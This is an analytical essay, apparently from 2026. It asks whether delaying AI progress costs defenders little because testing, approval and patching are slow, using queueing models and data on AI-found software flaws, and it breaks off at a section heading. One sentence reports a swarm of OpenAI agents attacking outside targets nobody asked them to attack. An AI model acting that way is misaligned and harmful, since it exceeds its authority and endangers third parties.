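# Does slow adoption of defenses make it cheap to delay AI progress?

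## The claim to be judged and what "cheap" means

AI pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in AI capability without stopping it permanently. It became a live policy question in 2026. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

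One objection to pacing AI progress is that it delays defenses. AI systems can search software for security holes, propose vaccine designs and help researchers watch other AI systems for misbehavior, so slowing AI may leave people exposed for longer to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Some people reply that these defenses take so long to test, approve and install that a delay at the start hardly matters.

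Judging that reply requires following a defense from beginning to end. A defense pipeline is the series of stages between a new capability and protection in use: discovery or design, testing, approval or release, production, and uptake, when people or organizations start using the defense. Suppose the program that runs a hospital's patient records has a flaw. A person or an AI system has to find it. A developer then writes a correction, called a patch, and checks that it breaks nothing else, and the vendor releases it. Production hardly counts as a stage here because copying software costs almost nothing. The hospital remains as exposed as before until its own technicians install the patch, which may take them months if they can't shut the records down during a shift.

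A vaccine goes through the same stages at a different speed. Researchers choose a piece of the virus for the immune system to learn to recognize and design a molecule that presents it. They test the vaccine in animals, then in increasingly large groups of people. A regulator reviews it, factories fill the vials, and people agree to be injected.

The stages that find or design a defense are upstream, and those that test, approve, make, install or accept it are downstream. The binding constraint is the stage whose capacity currently limits the output of the whole pipeline. If a regulator can review ten vaccines a year and designers send it forty, a forty-first only adds to the backlog, which is the work that has left one stage and is waiting for the next.

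### The argument in three lines

1. Faster AI progress produces more defenses, or better ones.
2. Few of those defenses reach use, because the downstream stages are slow.
3. So a delay to AI capability costs defenders little.

The last line doesn't follow from the two lines above it alone. "More or better" covers two different gains. If AI only adds candidates to a full queue, the regulator with ten slots approves ten vaccines either way. But if AI produces one candidate that is much better than the rest, the regulator can take it first, and people get a better vaccine that same year even though the queue moves no faster. Similarly, "few reach use" doesn't specify which few, and they may include the patch for a flaw that attackers were about to exploit.

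### What the 2026 proposals would delay

The most prominent call came in September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants each company to host outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries to coordinate with each other, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

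He considers the forgone benefits large. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits".

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the call into an outline for US legislation. Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its great benefits. He also expects AI systems, "pointed in the right direction", to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is the first line of the argument, although Amodei still wants to slow down.

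His main speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. The rule bars only that use, so a software vendor or a vaccine laboratory could use the new model as soon as the company released it. Defenders would lose out only because the models after it would arrive later.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day that this was not enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for an international deal, and says he thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown. He quotes Amodei's remark about great benefits but gives priority to preventing existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence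 how to build it safely. He does not estimate how large the lost benefits would be.

The size of that loss matters more when other objections no longer apply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first, but two of Amodei's reasons against pausing would remain, the lost potential and his belief that companies can build AI safely.

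Larsen and Dean (2026), colleagues of Lifland, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor verify the figures, and then move capacity out of research on new capabilities. In their worked example, that research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's computing, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This could give defenders more use of existing models while delaying better ones. Fist and Khan similarly argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall if talent and computing power move to spreading AI and to problems such as cyberdefense and biodefense, but they warn that slowing AI progress "should not be taken lightly".

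The estimated delays differ by more than a hundredfold, and the length of a measure is a poor guide to the delay it causes.

| Measure | Estimated delay to AI progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run (the first, largest phase of training), while research continues | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
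| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and about 3.5–5 months, to the same two milestones | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year, to a runaway acceleration of AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from one group, which wants to slow AI more than Amodei does. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean describe theirs as rough. All of the estimates measure delay to AI milestones, and a tool that finds software flaws could be delayed by more or less than that.

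ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes pacing from rules that make companies hold back finished models for safety tests, because under such rules capability keeps growing inside the company. Holding models back may still be a more direct loss than pacing for defenders outside the company, who cannot use a tool that already exists unless someone arranges early access.

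### Where the slow-adoption premise comes from

The second line of the argument comes mostly from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whose essay on AI as "normal technology" the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate invention (new AI methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Different factors limit the speed of each. Pacing slows invention, but a patch that a hospital's technicians haven't yet installed is held up at adoption.

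Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly historical and mostly from outside security. Electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and work around them. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a reason why careful institutions adopt slowly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They infer that economic change will take decades, and that the speed at which researchers improve the underlying methods does not directly affect what AI does to society.

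That last inference is hard to use as an argument for pacing. Narayanan and Kapoor reach it because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. If so, slowing invention would give up few benefits, but it would also prevent little harm. They argue for resilience and against drastic interventions, and they do not recommend pacing. A supporter of pacing who relies on slow diffusion has to explain why harm would spread faster than protection. Perhaps it would, since attackers don't need a regulator's approval, but that takes a separate argument about attackers and about the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

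The AI Futures Project disputed the premise in a reply to the essay. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative institutions, "whereas in fact the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive." Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. The most important adopters in the group's forecasts are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military.

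How far this damages the argument depends on the defense. A doctor can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but a vaccine needs approval before she can give it to patients. Slow adopters also matter a great deal for vaccines, because one clinic would do little to stop an epidemic if everyone else waited. Software varies. A vendor that updates its customers' machines automatically can protect millions of them quickly, while a hospital that installs its own patches protects only itself. The reply is strongest for defenses against misaligned AI, where the developer and first user are often the same company, with long practice in using new models and no outside regulator to wait for. I would not expect slow adoption to offset much of a delay there.

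### Who has argued what

The whole argument, as applied to defenses, seems to have no standard statement. Its parts appear in different places, often in work by people who draw other conclusions from them.

*Stop the AI Pause*, which the R Street Institute published in 2023 against a proposed six-month freeze, concedes that many AI breakthroughs will "take years to work their way through" development, deployment and adoption. It also warns that a pause might mean delaying or forgoing medical advances. Both can be true, because a process can be slow without having a backlog. If every vaccine takes seven years from design to approval and none of them waits in line, a design that starts a year late arrives a year late, and defenders bear the whole delay. Later stages absorb a delay only where work is already waiting for them.

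Amodei predicts such a pile-up in medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the US and European regulatory pipelines and that, without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system. He proposes reforming approval, which he thinks may also help biodefense. He adds that drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials, so better drug design can shorten the later stages. This counts against treating design and the later stages as independent.

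In biodefense, the premise comes from Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. He writes that "the tool isn't the defence", because releasing a model does not show that vaccine developers need it, know about it or can fit it into their work. He wants governments and AI companies to give defenders the newest models first, and he suspects that some countermeasures have already been lost because scientists got these models late. So he accepts that uptake is slow but still thinks access to better AI is valuable.

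The closest thing to the full argument is about businesses. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites survey results in which 88% of organizations used AI somewhere, but the use of AI agents stayed in single digits across almost every business function. It also cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. The article argues that firms have not made full use of the AI they already have, and that this "only strengthens the case for hitting the brakes". Extending this argument to defenses is a large step, because a firm that reorganizes late can still get most of the productivity gain, while a patch that arrives after a break-in does not bring back the stolen records.

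### What makes a delay cheap

Delaying AI capability is cheap for defenders when it adds little expected harm by postponing or preventing protection. Expected harm is the damage from each possible attack or outbreak, weighted by its probability. A two-month delay to a patch does no harm if nobody exploits the flaw in that time, but a great deal if someone uses it to shut down a hospital. The same delay to a vaccine does far more harm during an epidemic than between epidemics, though an emergency may also let a regulator authorize the vaccine sooner.

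The definition should include "never" because defenses can be abandoned before they are deployed. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. The company did this for commercial reasons, not because of an AI slowdown, but a delay in AI progress could also end a project if it outlasted the project's funding.

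The definition leaves out lost profits and delayed cures for ordinary diseases, and these losses may be large. It also leaves out any benefit from slowing attackers or giving alignment researchers more time. Whether a delay is cheap for defense therefore doesn't settle whether it is worthwhile.

Evidence that a three-month delay is cheap does not show that a ten-year delay would be. A backlog of unadopted defenses that lasts through a delay of two or three months may run out during the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. Regulators may also reform in that time, so that the shortage is of new defenses rather than of approvals.

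A slowdown also differs from a halt, although the upstream stages would continue even if capability growth halted. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could go on using today's, and that "we're nowhere near making the most" of those. Security researchers could keep using existing models to search for flaws, and laboratories could keep designing vaccines. They would get better tools later under a slowdown and no better tools during a halt. Both would hold back the defenses that today's models cannot produce, however long and skillfully people use them.

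## Calculating what an upstream delay costs

The size of the backlog at the later stages and how fast they clear it determine how much of an upstream delay they absorb. A defense with no backlog ahead of it needs a separate calculation.

### The slowest station

Eli Goldratt, who developed the theory of constraints on factory lines, defined a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal". *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) illustrates this with a line of six workstations that can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 items an hour. Customers would buy 12 an hour, but the line delivers only 10 because every item has to go through the fourth station. Making the first station ten times faster would only pile up unfinished items further along the line.

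Managers who follow Goldratt keep a stock of half-finished items in front of the slowest station. If one of the first three stations breaks down, the fourth works from the stock until it runs out. Suppose the stock is 40 items, enough for four hours. If the breakdown lasts three hours, the line loses no output. If it lasts five hours, the line loses ten items and can't catch up later, because the fourth station has no spare hours.

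In a defense pipeline, the stock is the backlog. The free period is the time the backlog lasts, so an upstream stage can stop for that long before downstream output falls.

### Amdahl's law

Goldratt's theory deals with how many items come out per hour, while Amdahl's law deals with how long one job takes. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would speed it up less than people hoped. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which seemed to need to run in sequence. Speeding up the rest would be wasted effort unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

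Amdahl gave no equation, but the standard form is simple. If a share p of a job runs k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies this to chip design with AI. If writing the design takes 20% of the time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole job runs only 1.235 times as fast. Even an instantaneous design step would give just 1.25. (Wang chose the 20% as an illustration and did not measure it.)

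Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a more powerful computer to solve the same problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three problems on 1,024 processors. The sequential share was 0.4–0.8%, so Amdahl's law allowed a speedup of at most 250. They measured speedups of more than 1,000, because they had made the problems bigger and the sequential part had not grown. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same point to AI-assisted work, where people can use AI agents to complete more routine tasks in the same time.

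Gustafson's objection applies to defenses when the slow step happens only once. A hospital that sets its machines to update themselves does roughly the same work whether ten patches follow or a thousand. But if a developer has to check and rewrite code for every flaw, the slow work grows with the number of flaws, and finding more of them only adds to the backlog.

### Findings, fixes and the free period

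Suppose AI systems and people together find a flaws per day in some body of software, developers can fix s per day, and B known flaws are waiting to be fixed. When a is larger than s, the backlog grows every day and the developers never run out of work. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company's repair staff this way, with the backlog changing by the number of new flaws minus the number fixed, and fixes limited by the staff's capacity.

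Now let discovery stop for D days. The developers would have made sD fixes in that time. With nothing new coming in, they can make no more than B. So, as long as a is at least s,

fixes lost = max(0, sD − B)

and the free period is B/s.

Suppose a = 25, s = 1.5 and B = 1,500. The repair rate, s, is close to the one implied by Anthropic (2026), which reports that developers had patched 629 of the flaws its models found in open-source software over about a year. The free period is 1,500/1.5 = 1,000 days. If discovery stops for a year, developers make the roughly 547 fixes they would have made anyway, and more than 900 flaws remain unpatched at the end.

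The same backlog runs out much sooner in an emergency. If a wave of attacks leads software companies to move programmers from new features to repairs, and s rises to 15 for that year, the free period drops to 100 days. Developers could have made 5,475 fixes over the year, but they have only 1,500 flaws to work on, so the halt prevents 3,975 fixes. An upstream delay therefore prevents more fixes when the downstream stages move faster.

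If discovery slows without stopping, the backlog shrinks each day by the repair rate minus the discovery rate. With discovery halved to 12.5 a day and repairs at 15, the backlog shrinks by 2.5 a day and lasts 600 days, so no repairs are lost that year.

| Situation during the year | Flaws found per day | Fixes possible per day | How long the backlog lasts | Fixes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery stops | 0 | 1.5 | 1,000 days | 0 |
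| Discovery stops in an emergency | 0 | 15 | 100 days | 3,975 |
| Discovery halves in an emergency | 12.5 | 15 | 600 days | 0 |
| AI stops improving in an emergency, but present models keep searching | 25 | 15 | It keeps growing | 0 |

The last row is closest to what pacing would do, at least at first. But discovery with a fixed set of tools probably slows. Faghani makes the discovery rate proportional to the number of flaws still hidden, so a model that has already searched a program finds fewer and fewer, until most of what it finds is newly introduced. A better model may find flaws that the old one never could. After a few years of frozen capability, the row with halved discovery may be more accurate.

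The developers had nothing to fix for 265 days of that year. After discovery resumes, they remain 3,975 fixes behind where they would have been, unless someone adds capacity. How much this matters depends on how likely such an emergency is and on what the missing fixes would have prevented.

If discovery is slower than repair, halting discovery reduces the number of fixes almost immediately. Suppose people find one flaw a day, developers can fix 1.5 a day, and no flaws are waiting to be fixed. Halting discovery for a year then loses all 365 fixes developers would have made that year, because they have no backlog to work through.

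The formula also needs an accurate count of B. A list of AI-found flaws contains false alarms and repeats, which give developers nothing new to fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its total of reported flaws in November after finding many duplicates. If a third of the 1,500 were repeats, the free period would fall from 1,000 days to 667 in normal times and from 100 to 67 in the emergency.

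Similarly, s should count fixes at the stage that limits protection. If developers release 1.5 patches a day but hospitals install only one, installation is the limiting stage, and a backlog of uninstalled patches lengthens the free period.

### One defense with nothing ahead of it

Consider a vaccine that takes one year to design and nine years to test, approve and produce. New AI would cut the design time to 0.1 years, so the project would take 9.1 years instead of 10. By Amdahl's law, with p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is about 1.1 times as fast. This small speedup does not show that delaying the AI would do little harm.

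Suppose the new AI arrives two years late. If present tools could also design the vaccine, the laboratory can start today, finish in year 10, and lose at most 0.9 years compared with having the new AI now. In general, the laboratory loses either the length of the delay or the time the new AI would have saved, whichever is shorter.

If the laboratory could not design the vaccine without the new AI, it would have to wait two years to start, and would finish in year 11.1 instead of 9.1. The nine years of slow downstream work would not reduce the two-year delay, because that work could begin only once the design existed.

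A small speedup is evidence that a delay would do little harm only if present tools would eventually finish the job. Amdahl's formula compares a faster way of doing a job with a slower way that also finishes it. If the old tools never finish, there is no old time to compare with, and the formula can't measure how much the new tool is worth.

Even when they would, the 0.9-year limit applies only if the laboratory starts now. A laboratory that expects the better model next month may wait for it. If the model is then postponed a month at a time for two years, the laboratory can lose all that time on a vaccine it could have designed at the start.

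Present tools can often produce a substitute, but a worse one. Suppose they could design a vaccine that prevents 50% of cases, the new AI could design one that prevents 90%, and both could go through testing at the same time. If the new AI arrives on time, people get the better vaccine in year 9.1. If it arrives two years late, they get the weaker vaccine in year 10 and the better one in year 11.1. They go without any vaccine for an extra 0.9 years, then have only the weaker one for another 1.1. The combined harm is about the same as losing the better vaccine for 1.4 years. That figure would be between 0.9 and two years, depending on how good the substitute is.

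The effect of an upstream delay also depends on how much of the nine years is waiting and how much is work. Wang points out that a faster design step may save no time if the design was already waiting for a mandatory review. If a vaccine has a trial site booked for the start of year three, a design ready in year 2.1 starts its trial on the same day as one ready in year 0.1. But much of a vaccine trial consists of following people to see who falls ill, and a late design delays that follow-up by the same amount.

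If a vaccine joins the back of a regulator's queue two years late, it will probably also come out two years late. Another vaccine takes its place, so whether people are worse off depends on which vaccine that is.

### When the backlog formula holds

The conclusion that an upstream delay costs defenders nothing rests on four assumptions.

1. The items in the backlog are interchangeable.
2. Downstream capacity does not depend on AI capability.
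3. The same stage remains the constraint.
4. The delay is shorter than the free period.

The first is the easiest to break, because sensible people fix dangerous flaws first rather than in the order they arrive. Virtamo's *Priority queues* describes the usual rule, in which a worker who becomes free takes the next item from the most urgent line that isn't empty.

If 4% of new findings in the example are critical, one critical flaw is found each day. The developers can fix 1.5 flaws a day, so they fix each critical flaw as it comes in and spend the rest of their time on minor ones. All 1,500 flaws in the backlog are therefore minor. If discovery stops for a year, the developers still make their 547 fixes, and the formula correctly gives a loss of zero. But all 547 fixes are now to minor flaws, while 365 would have been to critical ones if discovery had continued, so the free period for critical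 flaws is zero days.

If critical flaws arrive faster than developers can fix them, the backlog may contain critical flaws too, and these have a free period of their own. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them as of May 2026, so its program seems to have been in that position. Suppose 10% of findings are critical, or 2.5 a day, and 150 of the 1,500 flaws waiting are critical. If developers work only on critical flaws and fix 1.5 a day, those 150 last 100 days. A year's halt then loses nearly 400 critical fixes, even though the whole backlog would have lasted 1,000 days. Anyone using the formula should therefore apply it separately to the most serious items.

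Developers who are better at finding the critical flaws in their backlog depend more on new ones being discovered, so they lose more from a delay. If developers instead picked flaws at random from a backlog in which 4% were critical, they would fix about 22 critical ones in a year whether or not discovery continued.

Faghani assumes that once findings arrive faster than staff can assess them, the ranking gets worse and dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. According to Wang, any checking stage keeps up only if the number of items let in, times the work each one takes, stays below what the staff can do. If each finding takes an expert two hours, and each expert has six hours a day for this work, twenty-five findings a day need nine experts. A quick filter that lets through only the ten most worrying each day would cut that to four, though it may also discard an important one.

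This suggests that slower discovery could even help defenders, by giving them time to sort the flaws they've found. Faghani's simulations show risk rising as AI speeds up discovery, but part of that result comes from the assumption that only flaws already in the backlog add to the risk of a break-in. A flaw that defenders haven't found does no harm in the model. Attackers with their own AI could find it, so the simulations can't establish that defenders are better off finding fewer flaws.

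Differences in severity also make the queue more like the single project. Anthropic says that many publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones. If some of those are also the most dangerous, delaying better models delays the discovery of flaws that would have been fixed first. Fixing the thousands of lesser flaws in the backlog doesn't make up for that, just as other vaccines can't replace one that only the new AI could design.

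The second assumption fails if the delayed AI would also have done some of the downstream work. AI can write patches in addition to finding flaws. Anthropic reports that companies used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Suppose a new model would double s from 1.5 to 3. Delaying it by a year loses about 547 fixes. A backlog of 1,500 guarantees this loss, because it would have kept the extra capacity busy. In Faghani's simulation with discovery running eight times faster than normal, doubling repair capacity left a backlog of 0.33, compared with 0.88 when the company only separated its systems from each other. The parameters are assumed, so the sizes mean little, but the direction follows from the arithmetic.

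The third assumption is that the constraint stays in the same place. Blackstone begins with a market that buys eight items an hour from a line that can make ten, so demand is the constraint. Then the company hires another salesperson, demand rises to 12, and the fourth station becomes the constraint. If managers raised the fourth station's capacity, they would soon have to consider the second station, which can handle only 12.

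In the software example, suppose developers became able to fix 30 flaws a day while discovery stayed at 25. Discovery would now be the constraint. The backlog would last only 50 days after a halt, and a year's halt would lose 9,125 fixes, as many as a year of discovery would have supplied. The simple formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that the developers would never have run out of flaws to fix. Someone who relied on a measurement of the backlog from before the change would wrongly conclude that a year's halt would lose no fixes.

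The last assumption, that the delay is shorter than the free period, is hard to check by simple division because s isn't constant. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, studied bug records from open-source software and security tickets from a logistics company. New items came in bursts, some took far longer to fix than others, and the capacity to fix them changed over time. The researchers therefore split each record into periods and estimated capacity separately for each. They report estimating the organizations' resources with 91–96% accuracy.

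An average from a quiet year can badly understate how many fixes a halt would lose. If developers fix 1.5 flaws a day for most of a year but 15 a day during surges totaling 80 days, they could make about 1,628 fixes, more than the 1,500 flaws waiting. A year-long halt would then lose 128 fixes, even though the backlog is nearly three times what developers would fix in a year at the quiet rate. If the surges came late in the year, those fixes would be lost while the attacks were going on.

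Even a delay that doesn't reduce the number of fixes leaves a smaller backlog to draw on during the next one. Blackstone wants the stations ahead of the constraint to have spare capacity so that they can rebuild the stock before something else breaks. At 25 findings and 1.5 fixes a day, discovery would take about 23 days to restore the backlog used up during a one-year halt. At 15 fixes a day, refilling an empty backlog to 1,500 would take 150 days, and a second halt during that time would start to reduce fixes sooner than the first one did.

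## Finding the constraint in software security

The rates in the software example, 25 flaws found and 1.5 fixed a day, come from a real program. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It did not release the model to the public because attackers could use it too. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Much of the internet depends on open-source code, which anyone may use and change, and its maintainers are often volunteers.

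By late May, Anthropic was reporting that the limit on software security had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. An AI company has an interest in describing its model as very good at finding flaws, but the counts for the later stages are harder to inflate because they depend on outside reviewers and maintainers.

### From 38,000 candidates to 629 fixes

The May column below comes from a chart by Anthropic that The Decoder described, and the November column from Anthropic's public dashboard.

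| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
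| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The security vendor Tuskira got the weekly figures of 25 and 1.5 by dividing the May totals by the roughly nine weeks the program had run. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* relays this analysis and describes all 1,596 reports as verified, but outside firms had checked only 467 of them. Anthropic sent the other 1,129 unchecked at the maintainers' request.

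By the later count, maintainers patched another 532 flaws between May and November, or about 3.2 a day, twice the spring rate. Anthropic sent them about 21 new reports a day in that period. The true reporting rate is probably a little higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At 3.2 a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch those if no more arrived.

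Other companies' searches have produced similar numbers. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called NOVA that uses several AI models to find flaws, check that they are real and draft patches. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that after two months there were 14,090 confirmed flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, of which only 85 matched anything already public.

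The NOVA figures deserve less weight than Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 named none of the projects and did not say when it reported any of the flaws to maintainers. More than half of the findings came from 82 large projects. The share rated high or critical is 40% on one version of the standard severity scale but 29% on the previous version. Palo Alto Networks also sells a product that shields customers from flaws they haven't patched yet. NOVA is decent evidence that AI can produce findings in bulk, but the figures don't show how many were fixed.

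### Confirming that a flaw is real

An AI finding is only a candidate until someone has reproduced it. Six outside firms do this for Anthropic by triggering the flaw themselves, and they also judge how serious it is. Someone checks whether a fix already exists before a report goes to the maintainers. The firms confirmed 94% of what they had reviewed by November, so most of the effort does not go into weeding out errors. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that in May, 21,119 candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic. Between May and November, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the AI models added about 91.

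This human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step, limits how many reports go out but not how many flaws get fixed, because maintainers already receive far more reports than they can act on. If Anthropic hired six more firms, most of the extra reports would add to the 4,500 that maintainers have yet to patch.

Maintainers usually have to check reports from anyone else themselves. OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. Over the past twelve months it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published flaw. Each of the others took about as much expert time, sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit a weakness than to show that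 somebody can. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI-assisted reports had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Many of those reports were duplicates from people running the same tools on the same code.

Some projects responded by closing their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. One was curl, a program and library for transferring data that a large share of the world's software includes. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the closure in January after a year of rising numbers of junk reports (Stenberg, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*, 2026). On October 1, Google suspended reports of product flaws to its open-source bounty, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according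 to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google still accepts reports about its supply chain and promises an update in early 2027.

These closures are weak evidence that maintainers have too many real flaws to handle, because Google complained about false reports, which leave nothing to fix. Better evidence is the pause in payouts from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws found in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the company HackerOne attributed the pause to a shift in the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

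At curl, the junk reports stopped, but the workload still grew. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Google was still receiving mostly invalid reports in October, possibly because it paid for reports and curl no longer did.

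### Writing the patch

Maintainers answer quickly. Tuskira put the median time to acknowledge a report from Anthropic at about five hours. Writing a patch takes longer, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. This is strong evidence that more findings would not have helped those projects.

Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Since maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws by then, the average probably reflects the flaws that were fixed quickly. The company gave three reasons for the low count: many reports were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded.

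The November figures provide a rough test of the first reason, because by then the 90 days had passed for all of the May reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only about 39% of them, or somewhat more if many were duplicates. So the 90-day window explains part of the low count in May, but not most of it.

AI could also write the patches, which would loosen this constraint. 1Password, which makes password-management software, tested how well AI does this. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the study, called FLAWED. The researchers chose six serious flaws whose proper repair meant changing code in several places. One of them explains in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that all the flaws were less than two months old when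 the work began, so that the models would not have learned the official fixes in training.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 patches for each flaw: 20 attempts at every combination of nine prompts and three setups. Some prompts gave correct guidance about the cause of the flaw and others gave wrong guidance. The researchers threw out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Of the rest:

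- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected more than two thirds to succeed. With carefully checked guidance, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile. They blocked the known way of reaching the flaw but left the flaw in the code.

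Each attempt at a patch cost between two and three dollars, including automatic checks. One in four attempts produced a clean fix, so a good patch costs around ten dollars to generate. A maintainer has to study all four to find it, and 1Password did not include that work in the cost. AI therefore makes patches cheap to write but adds to the checking, which already takes up the maintainers' time.

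The 54% is probably too high as an estimate for ordinary flaws. The researchers picked six hard cases, and results varied widely among them. They also ran both models at default settings with limits on cost, and 1Password later acknowledged criticism that these constraints may have held the models back. Anthropic, responding to the study, recommended checking patches by running the code instead of reading it. Still, *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found similar problems in 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. The patches mostly kept the programs working, but 51.4% took a fundamentally wrong approach to the repair.

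Experience at curl falls in between. In November, Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, many with suggested patches. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the weakness it described. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

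In July the curl team had tried something close to an upstream halt by accepting no vulnerability reports for the whole month. The backlog formula depends on repairs continuing during a halt, but the maintainers took time off, reviewed new features and tidied the website, and the queue of other open issues grew a little. No emergency arose, although Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. A pause in findings may help volunteers stay with a project, but it doesn't automatically produce the fixes the formula depends on.

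### From patch to installation

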